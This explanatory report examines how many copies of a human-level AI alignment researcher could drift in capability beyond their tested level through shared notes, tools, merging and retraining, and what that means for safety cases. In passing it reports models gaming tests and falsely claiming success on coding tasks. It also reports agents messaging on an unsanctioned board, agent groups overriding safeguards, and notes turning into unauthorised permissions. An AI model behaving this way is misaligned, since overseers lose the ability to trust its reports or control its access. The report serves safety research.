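# Capability drift in a population of AI researcher copies that learns and is retrained

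## Plans that rely on many copies of a human-level AI researcher

Capability drift is a change in an AI system's ability, away from the level that evaluators measured, caused by the system's own learning or by retraining on its own output. It is a particular worry for one family of AI safety plans, in which developers would build an AI researcher about as able as a top human expert, test it, and then run a great many copies of it to work on making more powerful systems safe. The research would continue long after the testing. Human researchers who spend a long time on a problem usually get better at it. If the copies do too, the people in charge will end up relying on a workforce whose current abilities nobody has tested.

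### One model, many researchers

The *model* at the centre of such a researcher is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, its *weights*. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time until the outputs come closer to what the developers want. The weights then stay fixed unless somebody trains the model again. A model on its own takes in text and returns text. To let it do research, developers build a *system* around it, with tools for writing and running code, access to a computing cluster and often a place to keep notes. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction between model and system, and uses *agent* for a system that can act on an environment.

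Once a model is trained, a company can load the file containing its weights onto as many machines as it can pay for. Each running instance is a *copy* that starts with the same abilities as all the others. A good human scientist takes decades to raise and educate, while another copy of a model needs only the computing power to run it. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* cites company figures showing that in August 2026 about 30,000 agents were already doing research and engineering at any one time on the busiest internal platform at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. A *population* is all the copies at work on one research programme, together with the memory, tools and messages they share.

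Before developers rely on a system, they evaluate it by setting it tasks and recording what it does. They test a *snapshot*, the exact state of the system's weights, memory and tools at that moment. Evaluators look for *capability*, which is what the system can do, such as find a flaw in a security setup or design an experiment. They also look for *propensity*, which is what it tends to do, such as whether it admits that an experiment failed. The capability they find in the snapshot becomes the *vetted level* once somebody bases a safety argument on it. For example, a developer might argue that the system could not get past their monitoring even if it tried. That argument holds as long as the system stays about as capable as it was when it was tested.

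### The plan, step by step

*Alignment* is the work of getting AI systems to do what the people responsible for them intend. Present methods depend heavily on people judging what a system produces, and many researchers expect those methods to fail for *superintelligence*, meaning AI far more able than any human. The plan is to approach that point in stages and let each generation of AI help with the next. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describe it as a numbered sequence of agents:

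1. Developers build Agent 0, an AI system that can do useful alignment research.
2. Evaluators test what it can do and whether they can trust it. Above all they try to establish that it is not *scheming*, that is, covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective.
3. Many copies of Agent 0 work with human researchers on how to align the next model, Agent 1.
4. The research ends in an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that Agent 1 is not scheming, given all the evidence. If the estimate is good enough, developers release Agent 1, and copies of it join the workforce that assesses Agent 2.

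The process then repeats, and the quantity of interest in each round is P(Agent *N*+1 is not scheming | evidence), with Agent *N* supplying a growing part of the evidence. The hope is that each increase in ability stays small enough for Agent *N* and its human colleagues to manage. Humans do less with each round. Early on, they choose the research directions and put the safety assessment together, while the agents write code and run experiments. Later, the agents propose the directions and even the measures of success, and Bowkis and colleagues compare the humans' position to that of a funding body that reads the results of a grant.

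The second step is the least settled. The version of the plan in OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) included automated searches for bad behaviour and for suspicious patterns inside the model. Researchers would also deliberately train misaligned models to see whether their methods caught them. But alignment researchers interviewed for Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* (2026) knew of no standard benchmark or checklist that shows a model is fit to do alignment research.

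### Where the plan came from

In 2022, Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, proposed that the field should aim for a "minimal viable product" for alignment, meaning the simplest system that is aligned and capable enough to speed up the search for fuller solutions. Leike took the idea to Anthropic, where he now leads the Alignment Science team, and in January 2026 he wrote in *Alignment is not solved* that the automated alignment researcher "is in sight".

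OpenAI adopted the idea in July 2023 with its Superalignment programme, led by Leike and the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The programme aimed to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and then use vast amounts of computing power to scale up its work. OpenAI set a four-year deadline and promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured so far. Ten months later, both leaders had left and the team had disbanded. Leike complained that safety had taken second place to products, and OpenAI told reporters that its other research teams would absorb the work (Axios, *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands*, 2024). According to Fortune (2024), the company never provided the promised computing power.

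The fullest defence of the strategy is probably Carlsmith's April 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, in which he argues that people had been asking the wrong question.

For years Carlsmith had wondered how hard it would be for humans alone to work out how to build an aligned superintelligence. He now thinks the better target is AI labour that safely does every cognitive task in alignment research at or above the level of top human experts, which he calls an "alignment MVP", shortening Leike's term. Building one is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, so if people could build an aligned superintelligence unaided, they could also build an alignment MVP and would then have fast and plentiful help. He separates this from "hand-off", when humans no longer contribute to the safety or quality of the research. Carlsmith has since joined Anthropic, where he works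 on the "constitution" for Claude, and Bowkis and colleagues list his essay among the sources of the programme they criticise. Newer proposals, including the AI 2040 plan and a company roadmap, would go further and pause near human level for a time.

### Why human level

These plans aim for human-level AI partly because they don't need a more capable system. If people could in principle solve the alignment problem, then a system as good as people can solve it too, and thousands of copies could do so much sooner.

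The main reason to rely on a human-level researcher is that people can still check its work. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike argues that developers will be able to read and follow what a human-level alignment researcher does, since alignment research is their own field. In a 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that judging work is easier than producing it for many tasks, including alignment research. Above human level, developers can no longer count on being able to check the work. Leike compares this situation to improving a score on a test that one cannot look at and does not fully trust.

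A single human-level copy is also probably less dangerous than a superhuman system. A copy with the ability of a gifted engineer can do roughly the harm that such an engineer could do with the same access, and organisations have some practice in limiting that harm with permissions, logs and code review. A superhuman system might find ways to cause harm that none of its overseers had thought of. But Transformer quotes Carlsmith's own warning that AI systems capable and empowered enough to help much with safety would also be in a position to disempower humanity.

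How well people can check even human-level work is disputed. Bowkis and colleagues point to *fuzzy* tasks, which have no clear criteria for success, and in particular to those where human judgement is systematically wrong. One such task is deciding how much an honesty test on a weak model reveals about a strong one. If developers train agents to win human approval on this kind of work, the remaining mistakes will tend to be ones that human reviewers miss. Copies of one model are also likely to share their mistakes, so ten papers that agree may provide much less evidence than ten independent ones. As current examples of unreliable work, the paper reports that on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples. Reviewers can catch much of this today. The volume of work is a separate difficulty. *Anthropic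 says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (The Next Web, 2026) reported that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude writes more of the code.

The two descriptions of the target have different implications for drift. Carlsmith's "at or above" sets a minimum, which a population that improves after its test still meets. He also holds that human supervision could in principle still contribute to safety even if the researchers were significantly superhuman. Leike's confidence rests on people understanding what they read, so his plan requires something closer to an upper limit. Bowkis and colleagues expect more capable agents to produce more complex work that is harder to evaluate, so a rise in ability would remove some of the oversight that made human level attractive.

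### The fixed-profile assumption

Bowkis and colleagues explicitly assume that each agent is "released with a fixed capability profile" and keeps it until a successor takes over, a simplification that other versions of the plan tend to leave unstated. Ability rises in steps, from Agent 3 to Agent 4, and stays level in between. They offer this as a rough picture, and their argument about undetected errors does not depend on it.

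The plan's safety depends on the copies' capabilities staying close to what they were when tested. Suppose evaluators clear Agent 3, and its copies then spend six months on research, keeping what they learn and sharing it with each other. By the end, the population may be able to do things that Agent 3 could not do when it was tested. It is in effect an Agent 3.4, which the plan never assesses. Some of this drift would help, because a more capable workforce has a better chance of understanding Agent 4 and narrows the capability gap that the plan tries to keep small. But the evidence for trusting the workforce was gathered before it changed, and that workforce is now producing the evidence about Agent 4.

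The assumption could easily fail if developers use a technique that the paper itself calls promising. To keep an agent's performance steady as it moves from training to real work, the paper mentions *online learning*, in which developers continue to train a model on data from its deployment. A research agent that learned online would not have a fixed profile, because its weights would change while it worked.

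### Four ways for a system to learn, or not

Whether the profile stays fixed depends on where a system can store what it learns. Pacchiardi and colleagues distinguish a frozen system from three levels of *continual learning* (CL). The last column gives the situation as they described it in May 2026.

| Level | Where the learning sits | How long it lasts | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | Nowhere | Each query starts afresh | The standard picture of a released model |
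| CL1, in context | The context window, the text a model can take in at once | Until the session ends | Wide use in chat applications and agents |
| CL2, storage | An external store of notes, documents or skills | From one session to the next | Wide use, for example in chatbot memory |
| CL3, parameters | The weights, or the way the agent's parts fit together | From one session to the next | Active research |

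Bowkis and colleagues imagine a research agent that writes a test for scheming and names the file "scheming_test.py", so the model under test can see what it is being tested for. If the agent were a frozen system, a copy that noticed this mistake would be as likely to make it again on the next query. A copy that learns in context would avoid it for the rest of the session and then forget the lesson. A copy with an external store could save a note, and if the whole population shared the store, every copy could read the note the next morning. If the lesson were learned in the weights, no copy would need to look it up.

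Pacchiardi and colleagues express the same point mathematically. They describe a system by an internal state *z*, which includes its past inputs and outputs, memories and weights. The answer to a query *x* is drawn from a probability distribution *p*(· | *z*, *x*). In a frozen system, *z* stays at its starting value, so the same query has the same distribution of answers on any day and for any user. When a system learns, *z* changes with experience, and a test measures performance at one value of *z*. These changes can also make performance worse. Models already lose accuracy in very long sessions, and training in one domain can damage performance in others.

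Their third level covers only systems that adapt continuously and by themselves, not new versions that a developer releases. A laboratory that retrained its model every month on its copies' research would fall outside it. Retraining affects the vetted level in much the same way, because the new weights are not the ones that evaluators tested, so this report counts both kinds of change as capability drift.

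On this evidence, the fixed-profile assumption roughly holds for the weights of today's released models, but it already fails for many of the systems built around them. Research agents with permanent notebooks are ordinary products in 2026. Experiments are needed to measure how much a notebook adds to an agent's ability.

### How much AI research AI already does

The available measures come from the laboratories themselves and track how much work AI does, not how able any one copy is. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. People still set the priorities,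 and over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range had needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI aims to have a full automated AI researcher by March 2028. At Anthropic, researchers have set AI agents to work on alignment training itself in narrower experiments. Later in September, the company published its R&D Automation Index, which rates research tasks from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, full autonomy. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development as of August, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" means level AL4, where the AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was at AL3, where AI does large chunks under close direction, or above, and none was at AL5. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports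 that Anthropic acknowledges that no standard method exists for such an index and that using AI to rate AI's work carries risks. An earlier review also gives some reason for caution about the company's internal measures. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, concluded that an Anthropic staff survey on model use gave little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of its sample size and the framing of its questions.

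## What human parity and drift mean for a population

A plan to stay at *human parity* (ability about equal to that of top human experts) depends on how able the copies are, not how much work they do. With thousands of copies running, "human parity" can mean at least three different things.

### Three senses of human parity

*Per-copy parity* holds when one copy does about as well overall as a top human expert given the same research task and similar working time. *Population parity* compares all the copies, with the memory, tools and messages they share, to a human research institute working for the same number of months. *Per-skill parity* holds only if none of a copy's skills exceeds the best human level.

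A system can meet one of these and fail another. Suppose evaluators score two imaginary systems on five skills, where 100 is the level of a top human expert in that skill:

| Skill | System A, one copy | System B, one copy |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing research questions | 60 | 90 |
| Designing experiments | 90 | 90 |
| Writing up results | 100 | 90 |
| Programming | 110 | 90 |
| Finding security flaws | 140 | 90 |
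| Average | 100 | 90 |

If the average is a fair summary, System A has per-copy parity, but it fails per-skill parity in programming and security. System B passes the per-skill test but falls a little short of a top expert overall. Ten thousand copies of System B, each running at thirty times human speed, would put in as much working time as 300,000 people. They would get far more done than a human institute in any research that divides well into separate pieces. Ten thousand copies of System A might achieve less than we would expect from so many, because they would all be poor at choosing questions and could spend a week doing a year's worth of engineering on the wrong project.

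Published definitions don't settle which sense people mean. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's safety strategy for a system that matches or exceeds the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. In *From AGI to ASI*, also from Google DeepMind, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) use "human-level" for a system at about the median human level on most cognitive tasks, and they expect the first such system to be superhuman at many of them. Both definitions describe a single system and set a minimum, so a system whose skills rose would still meet them.

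The essay *The Problem* rejects the idea of "human-level" AI. It predicts that weak AIs will have a strange mix of subhuman and superhuman skills and that strong ones will fall well outside the human range. This is a good objection to using per-skill parity as a ceiling on every skill. Computers have beaten people at arithmetic for decades, so a copy with a calculator already exceeds that ceiling. In chess, Shah and colleagues give the best program's rating as 3643, against 2882 for the best human player ever. Per-skill parity is only useful for a short list of skills that could do serious harm, such as breaking into computer systems.

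The objection is weaker against per-copy parity, since a research project draws on many skills and strong ones can offset weak ones. *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, relies on strong skills making up for weak ones in this way. It says narrow superhuman skill is not clearly a problem, though such skill might make a system harder to oversee during training.

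The human baseline also changes, since people can do more with better software and textbooks, and more still with AI assistants. Genewein and colleagues fix the baseline by defining superintelligence as a system that outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working for ten years with 2010 technology. A claim of parity likewise needs to specify a date and the tools people have. Measuring drift avoids this problem because it compares a system with its own past.

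### Drift as distance from the tested profile

A system's internal state, *z*, is poorly suited to direct comparison because it contains a huge number of values, most of which correspond to nothing recognisable in behaviour, and because two systems may have states of quite different kinds. Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that psychologists face a similar difficulty and describe a person by a few fairly stable traits, since a full list of genes and experiences would be unmanageable. The equivalent for an AI system is its *behavioural profile*, *b*, a much shorter description made up of capabilities and propensities.

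At each step *t*, the system receives an input *x*, produces an output *y* and gets some feedback *r* from its environment. Its way of learning, *U*, turns these into a new state, and a projection *P* reduces the state to a profile:

*z*ₜ₊₁ = *U*(*z*ₜ, *x*ₜ, *y*ₜ, *r*ₜ)

*b*ₜ = *P*(*z*ₜ)

In a frozen system *U* changes nothing, so the profile stays at *b*₀, the one that evaluators tested. Capability drift at time *t* is the distance between *b*ₜ and *b*₀, counting only the capabilities. If *c* stands for the capability part of the profile, then

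drift(*t*) = distance(*c*ₜ, *c*₀)

The distance from *c*₀ can grow through losses in skill as well as gains. A safety argument usually depends on particular skills, so the useful figures are the changes in each of those skills. A population could stay close to *c*₀ overall while its skill at finding security flaws rose by half.

The starting point matters more than the choice of distance. Suppose a population improves by 1% a week, and a developer compares each week's system with the previous week's and investigates any change above 5%. The developer never investigates anything, and after a year the population is about 68% better than the system that passed the test. A 1% change would also often be too small to distinguish from test error. But the main reason to measure from *b*₀ is that the evidence for safety is about *b*₀. Last week's system is relevant only if somebody has made the safety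 argument again for it.

Pacchiardi and colleagues' profile excludes two things that also affect what a system can do: factual knowledge, such as a memorised password, and *affordances*, the tools and permissions that let it act. A note containing the administrator's password may let a copy get past the developer's monitoring without making it any better at security work. A note explaining how to find such passwords would change the profile, because it improves a general skill. A developer who tracked only *b* would catch the second note but miss the first, so a safety case must include a separate record of facts and permissions.

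Parity itself can cause drift, because the definition in Shah and colleagues includes the ability to learn new skills. Redwood Research argues that an AI that learned as efficiently as a top human expert could train on far more data than anyone sees in a lifetime, and would probably become very superhuman in many fields. Redwood tentatively thinks that AIs can take over safety research without learning that well, and that it would be better to rely on them before they do. Efficient learning might also need so much computing power that developers could use it only occasionally. If neither of these holds, a system that has per-copy parity when tested is the kind least likely to stay at that level.

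### Four changes that resemble drift

A population may achieve more this year than last because it has more copies, because they run faster, because somebody found a better way to use them or because the developer released a new model. None of these needs the copies to have learned anything. A developer who has kept the tested snapshot can check for each:

| Change | Test | Result that points away from drift |
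|---|---|---|
| More copies | Run today's number of copies from the tested snapshot, with lasting learning switched off | They match today's results |
| Higher speed | Give the snapshot and the present system the same number of working steps instead of the same number of hours | The difference between them disappears |
| Elicitation, which means drawing out ability that was already there | Give the snapshot better prompts, more attempts and better standard tools, but nothing the copies have learned since | It reaches the present score |
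| A new model | Repeat the training without the copies' research in the data or the methods | The gain remains |

More copies can make a group more capable even if no copy changes. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a report on a model trained with rewards for what a group of agents achieves together, lists as a safety concern that such groups perform better as they grow. Adding copies is not itself drift, but it can speed drift up. If copies can write to a common store, ten thousand of them will collect lessons much faster than ten will, and Genewein and colleagues note that identical systems could even pool their weight updates.

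Speed is the easiest of these to separate in principle. Redwood Research estimates that an AI with the ability of a top expert might run more than thirty times as fast, which would let it finish a month's work in a day without being any better at it. But some skills depend on speed. A copy that can complete an intrusion before a human reads the alarm can do something a slower copy can't, so a developer has to test for that ability at full speed.

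Elicitation is the hardest to separate from drift. Suppose a copy writes a note telling the others to try every experiment on a small model first, and their results improve. The snapshot could have worked that way all along. Redwood Research concedes that it can be unclear whether an AI failed to apply an ability or did not know how to do the task. The table distinguishes the two cases by where the help came from. If evaluators can bring the snapshot up to the new score on their own, they originally underestimated it. If they have to give it the population's notes, the population has drifted. Either way, the developer has a problem, because the real capability is above the vetted level.

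Developers can rarely afford to repeat a whole training run, so in practice they would have to check the records of what went into the new model. A new model can also be given a new *b*₀, which resets drift to zero. That is legitimate only if evaluators test the new model and someone makes a new safety case for its level of capability. A developer who moved the baseline with every release without doing this would only be comparing each system with the previous one.

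### A wiped library, a kept library and a merged specialist

If a population has frozen weights and a shared library of notes that the developer wipes on the first of each month, its capability may rise during the month as the library fills, then fall back after the wipe. Drift is then at most what a month of notes can add, and nothing accumulates over a year, provided that the wipe removes everything the copies learned. Removing everything is hard because the population's purpose is to produce work that can also help later copies. Genewein and colleagues count any stored product that saves later thinking as a route to improvement, including software tools, papers, proofs and simulators. If last month's testing software stays on the cluster, or this month's copies can read last month's papers, some of the learning has survived outside the library.

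Suppose the developer keeps the library instead. The weights are the same ones evaluators tested, but a copy with access to the library may do much better than it did then. This is drift, because the evaluators vetted the system with the memory it had at the time. A developer who retested only the model, without the library, would get the old score and miss any improvement.

The third population has 1,000 copies, and one of them spends months on computer security. Its score for finding flaws rises from 100 to 150, while the rest stay at 100. The average rises to 100.05, which no evaluator would notice. But the other copies can send their security problems to the specialist, so the population can now work at a level of 150. When the developer merges the specialist's learning into all the copies, the average jumps, and 1,000 copies can do that work at once. Merging changes how much skilled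 work the population can do more than it changes how good its best work is. Evaluators therefore need the highest score in each skill as well as the average.

Merging can also alter skills that nobody meant to change. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite a finding that including code in a model's training data improved its reasoning in ordinary language. They warn that a coding assistant working with a security researcher might become skilled at attacks as a side effect of improving at its legitimate tasks. The merged copies might also be better at security but worse at recognising a flawed experiment.

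### The comparison with human science

Human scientists are the best-known case of a population whose abilities grew enormously while its members' inborn abilities hardly changed. Physicists today can do things that no one in 1700 could have attempted, though nobody thinks their brains are much better. Genewein and colleagues divide the causes of such progress into genetic, cultural and cooperative evolution. Genes set what a brain could learn in principle, and they change slowly. Culture supplies textbooks, instruments and mathematical methods, so each generation does not have to work everything out again. Cooperation lets people specialise, and the paper remarks that Einstein could not have derived general relativity if he had needed to farm or hunt for his food.

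The comparison with humans firmly supports the conclusion that a population's capabilities can change even if its weights are fixed. Newborns' brains have barely changed since 1700, but science has advanced through stored knowledge and division of labour. Copies of an AI researcher can have both. In *Avalon-M1*'s experiments, agents with a message board posted their baseline results, set up internal leaderboards, shared useful pieces of work on request and built on what the others had done, somewhat like a research community.

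Human history is a much worse guide to how fast or how far the copies would drift. People pass on knowledge slowly, through speech and writing, while copies can share complete records of their experience, and a developer can duplicate a trained specialist with its memories intact. AI researchers may also improve the code and design of their successors, whereas human biology has barely changed. These differences all suggest faster drift.

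Others point the opposite way. A human brain changes a great deal during an education, even if its genes do not. Someone who has studied calculus for years can use it without looking anything up, and can see connections that a beginner with the same textbook would miss. A frozen copy, like the beginner, has to find the right notes and read them again for each new task, so a library may help it less than the same library helped human scientists. Human scientists also differ from each other, while copies of one model start with the same strengths and blind spots. Genewein and colleagues regard it as an open question how much a group of near-identical language models can gain from working together, and say that efficiency gains in today's AI groups often come from working in parallel, with specialisation often superficial. Finally, even very fast researchers have to wait for experiments to finish.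 History shows that a population's abilities can grow beyond those of its members, but estimating how fast this would happen with AI requires experiments on AI.

### Which parity a safety case needs

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe. One view is that per-copy parity is enough for a safety case, because people rely on research one result at a time. Leike makes this kind of argument for human-level researchers, saying that developers can read and follow their work. A proof's validity doesn't depend on how many copies looked for it, and a reviewer who can judge a paper by a top expert can judge an equally difficult paper by a copy. A larger population also has more copies available to check results. Redwood Research likewise wants people to defer first to AIs that are no more capable, per copy, than top human experts, partly because less capable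 AIs are easier to oversee on a given task.

The argument works best for results that stand alone. It is less useful for judging a population's conduct as a whole, where each action may look harmless by itself. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) warns that several simple systems might together form a "super-agent" with abilities and goals that none of them has alone. Its example is a group of agents that combine individually harmless abilities to override safeguards and carry out a cyberattack. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues argue in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) that general intelligence may first appear in groups of agents that each fall short of it. If so, evaluators who test agents one at a time could miss it.

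Agents' propensities may also change when they work with other agents. According to *Agentic Microphysics* (2026), agents that avoid deceptive alliances when evaluators test them alone may form them once they are part of certain communication networks. *Institutional AI* (2026) similarly argues that a system of agents can fail even if training has perfectly aligned every one of them. Some evidence is reassuring. In *Avalon-M1*'s safety experiments with the smaller version of its model, no agent took control from humans or joined a cyberattack, and at least 99% of the agents in an engineer's role refused to sign a doctored safety report. Those experiments measured what the agents were willing to do, but not how much more they could do as a group.

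Shah and colleagues note in a footnote that merely automating current human abilities and running them "at much larger scales and speeds" could lead to results qualitatively beyond what humans accomplish. They also expect supervision to become harder as AI systems surpass their overseers, especially at machine scale and speed, and they would not rely on human overseers alone for sufficiently powerful systems. The claim in the footnote is a judgement without experimental evidence, but Genewein and colleagues reach a similar one. They find it hard to deny that millions or billions of human-level instances, each running orders of magnitude faster, would amount to superintelligence. They also describe a single system at expert level across a broad set of tasks as arguably already a form of superintelligence, since no human is an expert in everything.

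On this view, population parity fails on the first day of the plan, as the plan's proposers intend. They want thousands of copies because a human institute would be too slow. Redwood Research imagines thousands to hundreds of thousands of instances working at perhaps fifty times human speed for months, or a decade or two of human working time for each instance. No developer could describe that workforce as equal to a research institute, so "human parity" in these plans can only mean per-copy parity, perhaps with a ceiling on a few dangerous skills.

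The sense of human parity that matters in a safety case depends on what its author claims. If the author claims that human reviewers can understand each result, per-copy parity is the relevant limit. If the author claims that the system lacks the ability to cause severe harm, which Shah and colleagues call an *inability* case, testing one copy is not enough. The developer needs to know how capable the whole population is at the dangerous skills, with its library, its tools and its full number of copies. Redwood Research prefers human-level copies, but it also requires the collective to behave well for as long as the project lasts.

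Most plans make both claims, so evaluators would need two vetted levels, one for a copy and one for a population. The population level takes much more work to establish. It is also more likely to go out of date, because notes, tools and specialists can make the population more capable without changing the score of a copy tested alone.

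## Learning through shared notes, skills and tools

The notes and software that copies leave behind can make a population more capable while its weights stay fixed. Most experiments on this kind of learning use a single agent working through a list of tasks. They show the mechanism well but are weaker evidence about a population of thousands. Agents may also share information when the system wasn't designed for it. METR reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board.

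### From one attempt to a reusable lesson

Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *ReasoningBank*, built a memory that starts empty and fills up as an agent works. Tasks arrive one at a time, and the agent never sees the correct answers. Suppose an early task is to find a customer's oldest order on a shopping site:

1. The agent attempts the task, keeping a record of its reasoning and actions. It reads the first page of orders and reports the oldest date there.
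2. A language model judges the record. It has no answer key, but the record shows that the list had more pages, so it labels the attempt a failure.
3. The model distils the record into a few lessons, each with a title, a one-sentence description and a fuller explanation. A success gives a strategy to repeat. A failure gives a warning, in this case to check whether a list continues before answering.
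4. The system stores the lessons by adding them to whatever is already there.
5. When a new task arrives, the system retrieves the lessons from the most similar past tasks. It measures similarity by turning each task into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
6. The system puts those lessons into the agent's instructions, the agent reuses them, and the new attempt goes through the same steps.

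On the shopping tasks, the judge's verdict matched the truth only 72.7% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues then simulated judges and found that the agent did about equally well with any judge accuracy from 70% to 90%. But the simulation flipped labels at random. A model judging alignment research might instead make the same mistake every time, as Bowkis and colleagues fear human reviewers do, and the store would then fill with lessons that share that mistake.

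Lessons can also become more general as they accumulate. In one case that the researchers traced by hand, advice about finding a user's information began as little more than "look for the navigation links". It later became advice to double-check identifiers, then to use search and filters, and finally to compare what the agent had found with what the task required.

### How much the notes add

Ouyang and colleagues compared ReasoningBank with an agent that had no memory and with Agent Workflow Memory (AWM), an earlier system that stores only routines from successful attempts. They used WebArena, a set of tasks on websites such as a shop and a forum, and SWE-Bench-Verified, where an agent fixes reported problems in real software. The figures are percentages of tasks completed.

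| Test and model | No memory | AWM | ReasoningBank | ReasoningBank, five attempts per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.5 | 44.1 | 48.8 | 51.8 |
| WebArena, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.7 | 47.6 | 53.9 | 56.3 |
| WebArena, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.7 | 40.8 | 46.3 | 48.8 |
| SWE-Bench-Verified, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 34.2 | – | 38.8 | – |
| SWE-Bench-Verified, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.0 | – | 57.4 | – |

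On the website tasks, Flash with the memory did better than the stronger Pro model without it. An evaluator who had cleared Flash without the memory would have been relying on a system more capable than Pro at those tasks. In software repair, the memory closed less than a quarter of the gap between the two models. The agents also needed fewer steps with the memory, and most of the reduction came on tasks they completed. On the website tasks, for example, Flash averaged 8.3 steps instead of 9.7.

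Some of the improvement probably comes from facts about particular websites, such as where one shop keeps its order history. The behavioural profile from the previous section leaves such facts out. Part of a third test, Mind2Web, uses kinds of website that are new to the agent. On that part, the memory raised the share of correct steps from 31.9% to 36.6% for Flash and from 35.0% to 38.1% for Pro, so the lessons do carry over to some extent. But the agents completed fewer than 2% of the whole tasks, with or without the memory. The memory also raised scores on WebArena's tasks that span several websites, by 3.4 to 6.9 points. Each task is worth about 3.4 points, so this amounts to one or two extra tasks.

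All of this is transfer from one kind of web browsing to another. These benchmarks don't test whether lessons from one research project would help with a quite different one. The models are also from early 2025. Newer ones may gain less from simple advice, though they may be better at writing and using it.

#### Whether the gains level off

The test runs were too short to show what happens over months. One limit on the gains from shared notes is how much a copy can read. ReasoningBank retrieves only the lessons from the few most similar tasks, so the ten-thousandth lesson helps only if it is better than the one it replaces.

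Space in the context window may be another limit. The essay *Prosaic Continual Learning* proposes that a model end each task by writing short memories that stay in its context window permanently, and detailed documentation that it can look up. Suppose the window holds a million *tokens* (the word fragments that models read and write), and half of it is reserved for the current task. Ten tasks a day with 1,000 tokens of new memories each would fill the other half in 50 days. At 1,000 tokens a day in total, the space would last for more than a year. The essay acknowledges that these numbers are invented, but they show that careful summarising can make the space last much longer. Raw records would fill it far sooner. According to Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference*, a million tokens hold at most half an hour of computer work recorded as screenshots.

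The essay also predicts that each new model will inherit the old notes and compress them. If new models can do this, the store of notes never really fills, and learning that seemed likely to level off within one model's working life continues into the next.

#### Whether many writers help

The closest evidence comes from an experiment in which Flash made five parallel attempts at each shopping task and compared the records to work out which lessons were sound before storing them. With ReasoningBank, the success rate was 49.7% for a single attempt and 55.1% for the best of five. Without memory, it rose only from 39.0% to 42.2%, so extra attempts helped more when the agent had good notes to start from.

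Taking the best of five attempts raises the score partly through luck. A randomly chosen attempt succeeded 53.0% of the time, so about 3 points of the gain came from better notes. Comparing the records also helped, since the best-of-five score was lower, at 52.4%, when the system drew lessons from each attempt separately. With AWM, the extra attempts raised the score of a randomly chosen attempt by only about a point, from 44.4% to 45.5%.

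This suggests that notes from many writers help more than notes from one, but only if somebody combines them. Five attempts at one task is a much smaller and less varied case than 10,000 copies working on different problems. A store of notes from that many copies would contain near-duplicates, contradictions and advice that worked only once. The copies might collectively find much more useful material but still have trouble retrieving it.

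### Routines and programs

A copy has to read and understand a note each time it uses one. Copies can also store a *skill*, which is a procedure for a recurring job, or a *tool*, which is a program that any copy can run. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey covering 683 papers, lists notes, skills and tools as forms of reusable state, meaning things an agent keeps from one task that can change what it does in a later one.

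AWM, which is roughly a library of skills, had mixed results. On WebArena it raised Gemini Flash's score by 3.6 points and Gemini Pro's by 0.9, but lowered Claude 3.7 Sonnet's by 0.9. On the tasks that span several websites, it cut Flash's score from 10.3% to 3.4%, and on unfamiliar kinds of sites in Mind2Web, both Gemini models did worse with it than with no memory. The routines it copied from old successes probably fit the old tasks too closely. ReasoningBank also learned from failures, which raised its score on the shopping tasks from 46.5% to 49.7%, but AWM's score fell when the researchers added failures to its store.

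Programs should matter more for research than written routines do, although there are no good measurements of the gain. Suppose one copy spends a week writing software that runs 500 variations of an experiment and flags the ones where something went wrong. Every other copy can then run those variations with a single command, without knowing how the software works. The whole population gains the software's abilities, and this gain does not depend on how well the copies read.

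Faults spread just as easily. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, studied agents that write tools during one task and reuse them in later ones. Agents built on leading models of the time, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5, created and reused tools with potential security flaws in over 76% of cases. When agents searched the internet for ready-made tools, they failed to spot and reject malicious ones nearly 93% of the time. The tests were designed to provoke such mistakes, and they measure carelessness, not gains in capability. But in a population that shares tools, when one copy carelessly makes or adopts a flawed tool, all the others get it too.

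In their survey, Chen and colleagues raise the subtler worry that harmless material can become unsafe merely because copies give it more authority. One copy records an observation in a note, another treats the note as an instruction, the instruction becomes a rule in a workflow, and the rule eventually determines which commands a tool may run. For example, a copy fixing a fault might reasonably record that "the backup server accepts this login." If a tool then uses the login whenever the ordinary server is slow, the note has become a standing permission that no one gave. Chen and colleagues argue that a stored item's usefulness is no evidence that the copies may use it more widely.

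### What the same notes do to conduct

Experience also affects *propensities*, and most of the measured effects are bad. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents built on seven models whose weights were kept fixed. The agents gathered experience from harmless tasks only, then received harmful tasks. The paper measured the *attack success rate*, the share of harmful tasks that an agent carried out.

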